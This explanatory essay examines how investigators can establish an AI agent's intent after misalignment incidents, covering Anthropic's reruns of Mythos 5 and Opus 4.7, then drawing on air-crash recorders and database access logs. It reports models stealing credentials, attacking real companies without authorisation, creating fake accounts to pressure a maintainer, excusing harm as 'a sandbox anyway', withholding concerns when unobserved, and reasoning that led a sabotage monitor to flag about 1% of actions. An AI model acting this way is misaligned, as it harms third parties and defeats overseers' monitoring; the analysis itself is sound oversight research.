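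Mythos 5's belief that a target was real did lead it to avoid that target, but only when the evidence left no room for doubt. In every rerun where Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model stopped trying to publish the package by the original route. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

Momentum may be part of the explanation. Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the named systems. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next move, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns came in between, it stopped only 40% of the time, although the reminder was still in its context. An instruction can therefore appear in a log and still have lost much of its effect.

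Reruns also showed that the transcript behind July's hopeful sign had made the research model look more careful than it usually was. When Anthropic restarted the model at the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It never did so when Anthropic substituted a fictional company's name, but always did when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the company was real.

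For Opus 4.7, the reruns supported its stated reasoning. It acted against the company in 67% of reruns when a record showed that the business was years old, compared with 69% without the record. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading data. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. But Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission and questioned this in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, it conceded every time that it lacked authorisation.

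These experiments start from contexts that already include the model's earlier conduct, so they may overstate how often it would misbehave from a fresh start. AI models also graded most of the results. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, which favours the conclusion that Mythos 5 barely changed its actions when it had evidence that its situation was real.

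### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real. This could mean the model had doubts it didn't write down. The descriptions can also contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

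The written reasoning also affected one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to treat the activity as allowed. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The same weakness could have affected Claude's review of the 9.2 million transcripts, which makes that search less reassuring than its size suggests.

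In the research model's case, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written in its reasoning about the harm it caused. Removing reasoning from every review would therefore miss some incidents. Reviewing each transcript both with and without the reasoning would catch more.

### Causes in training

To look for a cause in training, Anthropic first examined the tasks on which it had trained its models by rewarding success. It used a classifier to find episodes in which a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. The classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in this stage of training and 2.0% late in it, so training didn't appear to reward the habit consistently.

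In about 0.025% of its episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest conduct by saying that its environment was simulated, which it was. For example, it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission because "it's a sandbox anyway". Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to conclude they are in one whenever they are unsure.

Anthropic also had some training tasks that it had deliberately made impossible, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the released Mythos 5's training, partly because employees found a version trained without them more usable. To measure the tasks' effect, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further with a broader set of them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the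 released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the version with the extra tasks about 2.8. Anthropic now calls leaving out the early versions a mistake, though it found no single root cause.

The tendency appeared in more than one run. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. All three did so only while treating something about the situation as fake, and in this exercise they were correct. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports similar conduct against real people in its own tests, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

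### Biased reasoning, recklessness and intent

Anthropic replaced its July diagnosis with a diagnosis of two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model shows biased reasoning when it interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing, and recklessness when it continues a task even though this could cause harm. Mythos 5 showed both faults in their most serious form, while Opus 4.7's main failing was attacking a company it knew was real without checking that it had permission.

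Neither fault amounts to intent to harm, and the reruns are some evidence that the models had no such intent. If Mythos 5 had wanted to hurt real companies, signs that its targets were fake should have made it less likely to attack, but it went ahead about as often. The research model also carried on when its victim had a fictional name. Under the counterfactual definition, these models therefore did not intend to harm a real victim.

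They did intend the intrusions themselves. Mythos 5 wrote code to steal credentials and used the ones it obtained. Whether it "meant no harm" depends on which of these outcomes is in question, and the July account didn't separate them.

The evidence on scheming is less clear. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to hide evidence. However, Mythos 5 acknowledged harm twice as often when it thought operators wouldn't read the answer, which suggests that it withheld some concerns from people. Anthropic describes this effect as small, and it doesn't show that the model was pursuing a hidden objective. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

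### What investigators need besides logs

Two days before Anthropic's first account, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way across similar situations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent deceived people and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, as well as the questions about wider tendencies and training that OpenAI's terms had left out. Besides complete transcripts, its proposals call for several kinds of access, and the Anthropic case shows the use of each:

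- **The models involved.** Only reruns revealed that the research model's decision to stop was unusual.
- **The test environments, or similar ones.** Simulated exercises showed that Mythos 5 behaved badly from a fresh start as well as when restarted in the middle of an attack.
- **Staff.** The transcripts don't explain why Anthropic chose to release the version of Mythos 5 trained without the impossible tasks.
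- **Training data, with classifiers to search it.** These showed how often milder forms of the behaviour had occurred before the incidents.
- **Experiments that remove part of the training data.** Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 comes close to this, since one had more of the impossible tasks than the other.

METR also wants independent researchers to lead such investigations or review them in depth. Anthropic itself ran all the tests in its September assessment, often with its own models as graders. But it published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of the most serious case.

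Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic says METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period and interview employees, who may share confidential information. In July it had also said its talks with METR covered access to the models. Separately, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 16 October that METR researchers had received employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. On 5 December, METR's home page featured its investigation of the Hugging Face attack but no report on the Anthropic incidents, so the revised diagnosis still relies on Anthropic's own work.

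## Flight recorders and the intentions of pilots

Anthropic revised its account of Mythos 5 because it could run the model again. Air crash investigators can't do that with a pilot, so they infer what the pilot was trying to do from recordings and other evidence. They have decades of practice, and several proposals for monitoring AI are based on the aircraft "black box". Three crashes in which the pilots' actions came under scrutiny show how much investigators can establish from the recordings.

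### The two recorders

An airliner carries two kinds of crash-protected recording. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed, autopilot settings and control positions. The cockpit voice recorder stores sound from the pilots' microphones and another that picks up the whole cockpit. The data show which settings changed but not who changed them. The audio can show who was present and how they reacted, but rarely reveals a switch's position.

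Germanwings flight 9525 flew into the French Alps on 24 March 2015, killing all 150 people on board. Investigators needed both the flight data and the cockpit audio to establish that the co-pilot was alone when the altitude selected on the autopilot dropped from 38,000 feet to 100. The data show the change, and on the audio the cockpit door opens and closes about half a minute earlier as the captain leaves. BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, aligned the two recordings using radio calls and alarms that had left traces on both (*Final Report*, 2016).

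Even an undamaged audio recording can leave some actions unidentified. The BEA flew a similar Airbus to collect more than 50 cockpit sounds for comparison. In the accident recording, it detected over a hundred noises between the captain's departure and the impact, but most were too faint to identify, and it could not pick out the switch that locks the cockpit door. It therefore inferred that the co-pilot kept the door locked from the fact that the door stayed shut while people outside buzzed, knocked and finally struck it.

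### Germanwings 9525: the same setting on two flights

The co-pilot's later actions make it hard to believe that he selected 100 feet, the lowest altitude the autopilot accepts, by mistake. Over the next four minutes he adjusted the target speed repeatedly and finally set it to the maximum, so he had not collapsed at the controls. He did not answer eleven calls from civilian controllers, three from the military or four from the cabin, though his breathing is audible on the recording until seven seconds before the impact.

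The strongest evidence came from the previous flight, to Barcelona that morning, when the captain left the cockpit for about four and a half minutes. While he was away, the selected altitude was changed to 100 feet for three seconds, then to the maximum of 49,000, and then back to the altitude that controllers had assigned. It later returned to 100 feet for most of two minutes, then settled at 25,000 two seconds before the captain buzzed to re-enter. The aircraft was already descending on the controllers' instructions, and the autopilot's mode kept the changes from affecting its path.

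The BEA concluded that these actions "may be interpreted as a rehearsal for suicide". Carelessness could explain one wrong number, but it is a poor explanation for the same extreme setting on two flights, both times when the co-pilot was alone.

When the earlier selections became public, the BEA's director, Rémi Jouty, was still cautious about motive. He told Reuters, "I can't speculate on what was happening inside his head", according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. The final report attributed the crash to the "deliberate and planned action" of a co-pilot who had decided to kill himself. By then investigators knew from his medical history that he had suffered severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and that two weeks before the crash a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. He had withheld several sick notes from his employer. Tests on his remains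 found two antidepressants and a sleeping drug.

The co-pilot's relatives and doctors declined to be interviewed, and the experts who reviewed his medical file could not reach a clear diagnosis. The recordings alone would have shown that the descent was deliberate. The medical file was more useful for establishing his motive, because it made suicide a much better explanation than, say, a political attack. Neither kind of evidence shows whether he aimed to kill the other 149 people or accepted their deaths as a consequence.

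### EgyptAir 990: an act without an agreed reason

The recordings from EgyptAir flight 990 contain far more speech, but the American and Egyptian authorities never agreed on how to interpret them. The Boeing 767 crashed into the Atlantic off Massachusetts on 31 October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board led the investigation at Egypt's request.

NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) reconstructs the last two minutes almost second by second. The relief first officer, part of a second crew carried for the long flight, had asked to take over earlier than usual. The captain went to the toilet, leaving him alone. About 20 seconds later, the relief first officer said quietly, "I rely on God." A minute after that, the autopilot disconnected without the warning tone that would have followed a fault. The throttles moved to idle, and the nose dropped. He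 repeated the phrase, saying it eleven times in all.

The captain came back about 12 seconds into the dive and asked, "What's happening?" Soon afterwards the left and right elevators, the tail surfaces that point the nose up or down, moved in opposite directions. That can happen when one pilot pulls on the controls while the other pushes. The engines' fuel levers then moved to cutoff. The captain's last recorded words were "pull with me".

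#### Excluding a mechanical cause

The Board had to rule out a fault before it could attribute the dive to a person. It identified four combinations of failures that might have produced a similar dive and calculated the effects of each. Three of them would have pushed one elevator about 6 degrees nose-down and held it there. The recorder showed an initial movement of only about 3.6 degrees, and both elevators then moved in ways that a failed elevator could not. The fourth matched the recording for a few seconds at most. The throttles had also moved at 25 degrees per second, more than twice as fast as the automatic system can move them. In simulator tests, pilots consistently recovered from dives caused by the four combinations of failures.

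The Board blamed the relief first officer's control inputs and found his actions inconsistent with an attempt to save the aircraft, but it stated that "the reason for the relief first officer's actions was not determined."

#### Egypt's objections

Egypt's civil aviation authority replied that the Board had assumed suicide without offering evidence of a motive. It said the FBI had investigated the first officer's background and found no sign of a deliberate act. The Egyptian team argued in a 200-page analysis, described by the aviation journalist David Learmount, that a double failure in the elevator system fitted the recordings.

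Part of this case was sound. Investigators had found sheared rivets in the elevator systems of other 767s, so US regulators ordered inspections. But finding this defect in other aircraft doesn't show that it caused this dive, and the recorded elevator movements are evidence against it. Egypt also objected that Boeing had no validated data for speeds above 0.91 times the speed of sound, which the aircraft exceeded. That was a fair criticism of some calculations, but it doesn't apply to the first elevator movement, which happened at a lower speed.

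The Egyptian objections were stronger when they concerned what the pilot said. The first translation of the phrase he repeated was "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds like a farewell. The later translation was "I rely on God", which Egyptians often say when starting an everyday task. The words alone therefore reveal little about his purpose.

The first officer's calm is better evidence. His voice showed no significant rise in stress, and he never called for help. Egypt answered that a pilot may freeze in shock. That could explain why he didn't call for help, but not why someone kept pushing the nose down while the captain was pulling up.

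Unlike the Germanwings investigators, the Board had no earlier rehearsal and no medical history that explained the act. It had 25 hours of earlier flight data, which both it and Egypt searched for signs of a fault. Egypt saw an unusual pattern in how the elevators moved whenever a pilot disconnected the autopilot, but the Board considered the movements normal. After the report's adoption, Learmount wrote that the two official conclusions were "completely at odds".

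### Air India 171: a question and a denial

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people on board and on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published its *Preliminary Report* (2025) a month later. According to StratPost's *Timeline*, which draws on that report, both engines' fuel switches went from "run" to "cutoff" about three seconds after liftoff. DW reports that they did so one second apart.

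On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other answers that he did not. The preliminary report paraphrases this exchange without identifying the speakers. The exchange is compatible with a deliberate act by either pilot, an action someone took without realising it, or a fault neither of them caused. A denial would be more useful if investigators knew that the person making it had moved the switches.

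Investigators of the Air India crash had more than 49 hours of flight data and two hours of cockpit audio, according to FLYING's *Air India Crash Investigation Focuses on Fuel Switches*, so lack of data is not the obvious problem. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) stressed that the preliminary report contained no conclusion, and said the investigation included specialists in aviation medicine and human factors.

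The final report has taken longer than expected. On 29 July 2026 the government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism of the fuel control switch. According to *Air India Crash* (2026), a story from the news agency IANS, the manufacturer's facility in Seattle was still examining the thrust control module, and the minister said the final report was in its last stages. Five days later the German aviation site aero.de reported in *Indien* (2026) that there was still no comprehensive report.

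A sound locking mechanism makes it less likely that the switches slipped, but it doesn't identify who moved them. The Federation of Indian Pilots disputes that anyone did. Chitra reports in *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash* that the federation ran its own simulator tests and argues that the switches stayed in "run" for the first seconds, which would point to an electrical or systems failure. Checking that argument requires the full recorder data, not just the preliminary summary. It is too early to ask what a pilot intended until investigators establish whether a pilot moved the switches.

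In April 2000 the NTSB recommended cockpit image recorders that would show every control and what the crew did with it, and it listed EgyptAir 990 among the investigations that might have benefited from them. Video could show who moved a switch, but not why.

### Investigating without assigning blame

The AAIB is working under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the international standard for accident investigations. According to the foreword to its report, the sole objective is to prevent accidents and "not to apportion blame or liability". Courts and prosecutors deal with blame separately.

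The rule allows investigators to find that an act was deliberate. The BEA needed to know that the Germanwings crash was a suicide so that it could recommend supervising pilots' mental health rather than repairing a fault. Its eleven recommendations included follow-up for pilots with a history of psychiatric illness and protection against the loss of income that can discourage them from reporting that they are unwell. Once the voice recording pointed to a deliberate act, European law required the BEA to give the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities immediately. The BEA then continued its own investigation. United States law separates the two functions further by barring the Board's reports from civil suits for damages.

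Annex 13 also restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings for other purposes. A country may disclose them only if the responsible authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and later ones. Pilots who expect a recording to be used against them may speak less freely, and future investigators would then learn less.

Early disclosure can also distort the investigation. Egypt complained that American officials discussed the EgyptAir recordings publicly within two days of recovering them, using the faulty translation, before a working group had produced a transcript. From then on, it said, its team constantly had to answer the suicide theory. Egypt was a party to the dispute, but the sequence it describes would pressure any investigator to confirm the first story.

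AI agents have no careers to protect, so the reasons for shielding a pilot's words don't apply to them directly. The closer parallel is in training, where a model that is rewarded or penalised for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to reveal less. An AI recorder would therefore need a rule against such training, like the one OpenAI tries to follow, as well as rules about who may read the recordings.

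### Flight recorders for AI

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). It would continuously record what a robot's sensors detected and relevant information about its internal state. They argued that investigators would need such records to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that accountability and public trust would depend on these records.

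The closest thing a language-model agent has to sensor data is the text it received and the results of its tool calls. A robot that follows explicit rules can also log which rule it applied, but a language model's internal state is a huge set of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret.

A more ambitious proposal appeared in the magazine *Security Management* in 2026. In ASIS International's *How to Set-Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box*, Steve Tidwell, a threat-management director in the aerospace and defence industry, argues that ordinary logs capture what an agent did but not why. The recorder he describes would let investigators "audit an agent's intent". For every high-impact transaction it would log four things:

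| Logged item | Possible use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The policy or "training cluster" that the agent cites as its main reason | Gives testers a reason to check | The agent is reporting on itself, and a model can't reliably trace a decision to its training data |
| The top three alternatives it discarded | Suggests what to compare the action with | The agent may list options it never weighed |
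| The probability that the decision will succeed | Shows how confident the agent claimed to be | The number doesn't define success |
| A hash of each outside file read in the previous ten minutes | Helps confirm which files the agent read | A hash doesn't preserve the text, and older material falls outside the window |

The expenses agent shows how these records could fail. Suppose it logged a 90% chance of success for its Monday claim. That could mean a 90% chance of payment or a 90% chance of missing the audit, and an investigator would need to know which. The email about Friday samples, which the agent read the previous Tuesday, would fall well outside the ten-minute window. The logged alternatives might include "file on Friday", but investigators would still depend on the agent to explain honestly why it had rejected that option.

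Tidwell would also suspend an agent automatically if its reasoning drifted more than 15% from its historical baseline, but he doesn't explain how to measure that percentage. His storage design is more convincing. The recorder would send its logs to isolated storage that nobody can overwrite, which would make later tampering harder. But if a logged explanation was false to begin with, secure storage could give it more credibility than it deserves.

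#### What carries over from aircraft

The most useful feature of a flight recorder to copy is its independence from the person under investigation. The Germanwings co-pilot said nothing, but the data recorder stored his altitude selections. An agent's recorder should likewise take its entries from the surrounding software, as Shah and Kathrotia propose, and the agent should have no way to change them. This is a practical requirement because transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were falsified.

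Aircraft recorders are not fully independent either. When someone shut off the EgyptAir engines, the recorders lost electrical power in flight, and investigators had to reconstruct the rest of the flight from radar and wreckage. An agent that controls the machine storing its log could cause the same kind of gap. A second record kept elsewhere, such as the receiving company's own logs, would help fill that gap, as radar did.

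The comparison is weaker when investigators interpret the data. The NTSB could calculate how a 767's elevators would move after a particular failure and compare the result with the recording. Nobody has equations that predict what a language model with a hidden objective will do, or how its actions will differ from those of a model that has misunderstood its task. Investigators also know a good deal about human motives, which helped the BEA interpret the co-pilot's medical history. Training records and earlier runs can provide background on a model, but researchers have much less experience connecting them to a particular act.

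Investigators of an AI agent have a large advantage over crash investigators because they can repeat the decision. The NTSB's simulator could recreate a 767 but not the relief first officer. Nobody can test whether the Germanwings co-pilot would have begun his descent if the captain had stayed in the cockpit. Rerun tests let investigators check whether an AI agent would have acted differently in different circumstances, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

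An AI flight recorder should preserve what investigators need to rerun the agent: the exact version of the model, its settings, the full context at each step and every tool result. The four items in Tidwell's log include none of these. The company would also have to give investigators access to the model, which OpenAI did not do after the Hugging Face attack.

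## Database access logs and the reasons for access

In hospitals and police forces, thousands of employees look up sensitive records every day, nearly always for a good reason, and auditors have to find the few who were snooping. The access logs resemble an agent's memory log more closely than a cockpit recording does, because most entries show only that someone stored or looked up an item. Lawmakers and computer scientists have tried several ways of adding the reason to each entry.

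### Why databases log fewer reads than writes

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, describe the basic access log kept by CareWeb, the patient record system at the University of Michigan Health System. Each entry has four main fields: the time, the user, the patient, and a code for the action, such as viewing lab reports.

CareWeb logs reads as well as writes, but many databases log only writes. A database needs a record of changes to restore its data after a crash and to undo operations that fail halfway, but it doesn't need a record of reads to work. Reads also tend to be far more common than writes, and logging each one requires an extra write to disk.

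It can also be hard to tell which data a read accessed. Some databases log the text of each query, and Fabbri and LeFevre point out that working out which records a query used is then a problem in itself. The zeroclawlabs log has the same weakness because it omits search results.

For an agent's memory, reads often matter more than writes, because a note that never reaches the context can't affect what the agent does.

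### A chain of three entries

Someone may want to change a log after it is written. Shah and Kathrotia protect their records against this with a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash, or fingerprint, of the one before.

Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, whose output is 64 characters long. In a toy version that is easier to check by hand, each event is a four-digit number, so "agent 12 reads note 40" becomes 1240. The entry's hash is the remainder when this number, followed by the previous entry's two-digit hash, is divided by 97.

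| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 12 reads note 40 | 00 | 124000 ÷ 97 | 34 |
| 2 | Agent 12 reads note 55 | 34 | 125534 ÷ 97 | 16 |
| 3 | Agent 31 reads note 40 | 16 | 314016 ÷ 97 | 27 |

Suppose note 40 contains the audit schedule, and someone wants to hide that agent 12 read it. They change "note 40" to "note 41" in the first entry. That entry's hash is now 37, but the second entry still contains 34, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice the mismatch.

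The forger can correct the second entry to 37, which changes its hash from 16 to 19, and then correct the third, whose hash becomes 30. The chain is consistent again. The only remaining evidence is the original last hash, 27, which helps only if someone outside the forger's control kept a copy. That copy would also expose a forger who deleted the third entry, since the first two form a valid chain without it.

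Another flaw in the toy version is that "agent 13 reads note 37" also gives 34, so a forger could swap in that entry without changing the result. Nobody knows how to find a substitute entry that gives the same result under SHA-256.

The chain protects an entry only after the software writes it. If the software had wrongly recorded "note 41" in the first place, the hashes would have been 37, 19 and 30, as in the forged chain, and every check would pass. If the software had never recorded the first read, the chain would begin with note 55 and also pass. Some of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their tool records, and a hash chain would have preserved the false versions.

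#### A proposed format for agents

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash-chained log format for AI agents. It is an individual's draft, submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and expires on 29 September 2026. Each entry has eleven mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and the outcome of the action, both missing from the zeroclawlabs table. A session ends with a closing entry, so a log without one has either lost its end or come from a run that crashed. Entries can also be digitally signed, but with the agent's own key, so an operator who holds that key could rewrite the log and sign it again.

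To protect privacy, the format stores hashes of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool parameters instead of the text. It can optionally include a hash of the agent's reasoning. If the company has kept the full transcript elsewhere, these hashes can show that nobody has altered it since. Without the transcript, they are nearly useless for questions of intent, because nobody can turn a hash back into the text. An investigator could at best guess the text and check whether its hash matches. For example, if they knew that the expenses agent's note read "audit samples are drawn on" some weekday, they could hash all five versions to find the one that matched.

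### The file that Copilot read without an entry

A log can be incomplete even when no one has tampered with it, as happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files to answer questions. Microsoft says the system automatically logs these interactions for organisations that have auditing switched on.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without creating the expected audit log entry. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that he could make this happen at will by asking Copilot not to include a link to the file. That suggests the logging depended on the link in the answer, not on Copilot reading the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this method to go through confidential files unnoticed. Entries could also go missing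 by accident, which is how Korman found the problem while testing a product that relied on the log.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault more narrowly, as a gap in what the audit events recorded about files stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service. Korman reports that the log was empty, whereas an event with no file listed would at least show that the employee had used Copilot at that time. Either way, an auditor who searched for everyone who had seen the file would have missed the employee.

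Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August. It also said it had no plans to inform customers, whose older logs may still have gaps. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had reported the same problem a year earlier.

The gap was hard to notice partly because there was only one record to check. The log shows a file access when a person opens a file directly, but it is supposed to show a Copilot interaction instead when Copilot opens the file for them. If that entry is missing or incomplete, there is nothing to compare it with. An agent's memory log could avoid this problem if the memory store and the software running the agent each kept its own record of every read. A read that appeared in only one record would reveal a fault or an attempt to hide something, but neither record would show why the agent read the note.

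### Asking for the reason

The simplest way to get reasons into a log is to make people enter them. Section 62 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, in *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018), required police forces and other law enforcement bodies to log six kinds of operation on personal data, including consultation (looking data up). The log of a consultation had to make it possible to establish the justification for it, its date and time and, as far as possible, who had looked.

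Parliament removed the word "justification" in 2025 and kept the rest of the provision. The explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* give two grounds for the change: someone misusing police records is unlikely to record an honest reason, and capturing one would be technologically challenging for police systems.

The government's *Data (Use and Access) Bill factsheet* (2024) added that typed justifications were "rarely relied upon" and that dropping them would free up to 1.5 million hours of police time a year, worth about £42.8 million.

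#### The argument in the Lords

The House of Lords debated the change in December 2024 (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024)). The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones objected that it would remove a deterrent and evidence of whether someone had acted with malicious intent. He pointed out that London's Metropolitan Police had investigated more than 100 staff over improper access to information about Sarah Everard, who was murdered by a serving officer in 2021. The Conservative Viscount Camrose replied that anyone misusing the data would simply lie. Baroness Jones, the minister, agreed and said the time, date and user's identity were far more effective for detecting misuse.

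A false reason in a log can still be useful evidence, though the ministers are right that few people would confess in one. Suppose an officer looks up a neighbour and types "burglary on Mill Road". An investigator can check whether there was such a burglary and whether the officer was working on it. If not, the entry suggests that the officer knew the search needed an excuse, which a log of only names and times wouldn't show. The entry also commits the officer to one story before anyone asks questions. An entry such as "police inquiry" would be much less helpful, so the value of the rule depends on how specific the reasons have to be.

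The government's evidence that the reasons were little used is also weaker than it seems. Clement-Jones said that British police systems very rarely captured the justification, and that the previous government had extended the deadline for older systems to comply from 2023 to 2026. If so, investigators seldom relied on typed reasons partly because they seldom had any. Officers would then not have been spending much of the 1.5 million hours already, but would have spent them if their forces had followed the rule.

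#### The European original

The British rule came from EU law. Article 25 of the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement still requires logs that "make it possible to establish the justification" for consulting or disclosing data. According to the directive's preamble, the justification should follow from the identity of the person who looked, so an officer doesn't necessarily have to type a reason. For instance, if the log shows that the detective in charge of a case opened the suspect's file, the case records supply the reason.

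EU governments don't seem eager to follow Britain. The Council of the European Union's *Council position and findings on the evaluation and review* (2025) lists the duties under the directive that authorities find especially burdensome, such as doing impact assessments and answering people's requests to see their data, but it doesn't list the logging rule.

#### A reason field for agents

An AI agent can explain each memory operation in a sentence within moments, so the British objection about cost would hardly apply. The objection about honesty still would, and an agent's stated reason can also be wrong without any attempt to deceive, as when a model attaches citations to an answer it has already settled on. The stated reason would be most useful as a claim to check. If the expenses agent gave "finding the employee's bank details" as its reason and then searched for the audit schedule, the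 mismatch would be worth investigating.

The 2018 Act limits the use of police logs to checking that the processing was lawful, self-monitoring (including internal discipline), data security and criminal proceedings. A similar limit on agents' logs would rule out training models on the reasons they give.

The other feature concerns deleted data. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, advises police forces not to copy erased data into the log of its erasure, because that would defeat the purpose of erasing it. An investigator studying an agent would often want to read a note the agent had deleted, but if the note contained personal data, the company might have had a good reason not to keep it.

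### Inferring the reason from other records

Fabbri and LeFevre wanted to explain accesses without asking hospital staff to type a reason, which they thought would be too much of a burden. They noticed that the reason is often already in the database. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave on the day he opened her record, the appointment explains the access.

They defined an explanation as a path through the database that starts at the patient, passes through other records and ends at the user who looked. If Dr Dave looked at Alice's record, one explanation could be "Alice had an appointment with Dr Mike, who works in the same department as Dr Dave". "Alice had an appointment with someone" doesn't qualify, because it doesn't lead to Dr Dave. A general pattern for such explanations, called a template, can explain thousands of accesses.

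They tested the idea on one week of CareWeb's log, which held about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients:

| Accesses | Explanations allowed | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | The patient had an appointment, visit or document with that user, or the user had opened the record before | 90% |
| First time a user opened a patient's record | Appointment, visit or document with that user | 11% |
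| All, on the seventh day | The same as in the first row, plus links through colleagues | Over 94% |

Repeat access accounts for the difference between 90% and 11%. An earlier access is a poor explanation for a later one if nobody knows why the earlier one happened. For example, if an employee snooped on the same patient twice, the first access would count as an explanation for the second.

The 11% was low mainly because appointments name the doctor but not the nurses who work with them. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore used the first six days of the log to find groups of people who tended to open the same patients' records, such as the staff of the cancer centre. Their software found templates that used these groups, along with further data on lab tests, medication and radiology, to explain about 73% of first accesses on the seventh day. But the groups came from the access log, so colleagues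 who regularly snooped on the same patients could be grouped together, and each one's accesses could then be used to explain the others'.

To test how often the method would explain an access made without a reason, the evaluation added an equal number of fake accesses that paired users and patients at random. When the method used appointments, visits, documents and the broadest useful groups, about 93% of the accesses it explained were real. Adding the lab, medication and radiology data reduced this to 66%, so about one explained access in three was fake.

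Even the better figure is weak evidence about catching snoopers, because snoopers don't choose patients at random. They look up celebrities, as hospital staff did with Britney Spears in 2008, or people they know, who may well be a colleague's patients.

A missing explanation also doesn't mean that someone did wrong. One of the departments with the most unexplained accesses was a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines all over the hospital, and the data didn't record their visits. If 94% of accesses were explained, a week with 4.5 million accesses would still leave about 270,000 unexplained, which is far too many to investigate by hand.

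An explained access can still be improper. Dr Dave might have an appointment with Alice but read her psychiatric notes out of curiosity. The appointment gives him a legitimate reason to read them, but it doesn't show that he read them for that reason.

#### Explaining an agent's reads

The same method could help sort an agent's memory log by linking each read to a user's request, a scheduled job or an incoming message. It would explain the expenses agent's Monday search, since the agent had claims to file, but that explanation fits the innocent and guilty accounts of the search equally well. The method would be better at finding reads that fit no task, such as the agent opening the audit schedule while booking a flight.

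Applying this method to an agent's memory logs would require two changes. First, auditors should leave out the template that explains an access by pointing to an earlier one, because many agents check their memory at the start of every session and the template would explain almost every read. Second, they should take the records that supply the explanations from outside the agent. A doctor who wants to snoop can't easily invent an appointment if someone else keeps the diary, but an agent that writes its own task list could create a reason for any read.

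### Purpose as part of a plan

Fabbri and LeFevre's templates identify likely reasons but don't define what it means to act for a reason. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) define an action as being for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. In their survey of how people understood the word "purpose", this definition matched the answers much more closely than an older one, which required only that the action further the purpose.

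The main example is a doctor who works at a hospital and also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays with a new technique. The doctor takes a patient's X-ray and sends the record to the practice, saying this was to reach a diagnosis, but it also brings in a fee.

Tschantz and colleagues model the situation as a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing choices whose results are partly a matter of chance. At each step the person is in some state, picks an action and receives a reward, a number for how well that action serves the purpose. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The best plan is the one with the highest expected total:

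r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An action that could be left out without making the total any worse is redundant, and so is not for that purpose.

To see what an auditor could conclude, suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. A clear X-ray lets the doctor diagnose with certainty. If the X-ray is unclear, the doctor alone would be right 60% of the time. The practice's analysis would raise this to 90% but take one more step.

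| | Diagnose now | Send the record, then diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| Clear X-ray | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Unclear X-ray | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 |

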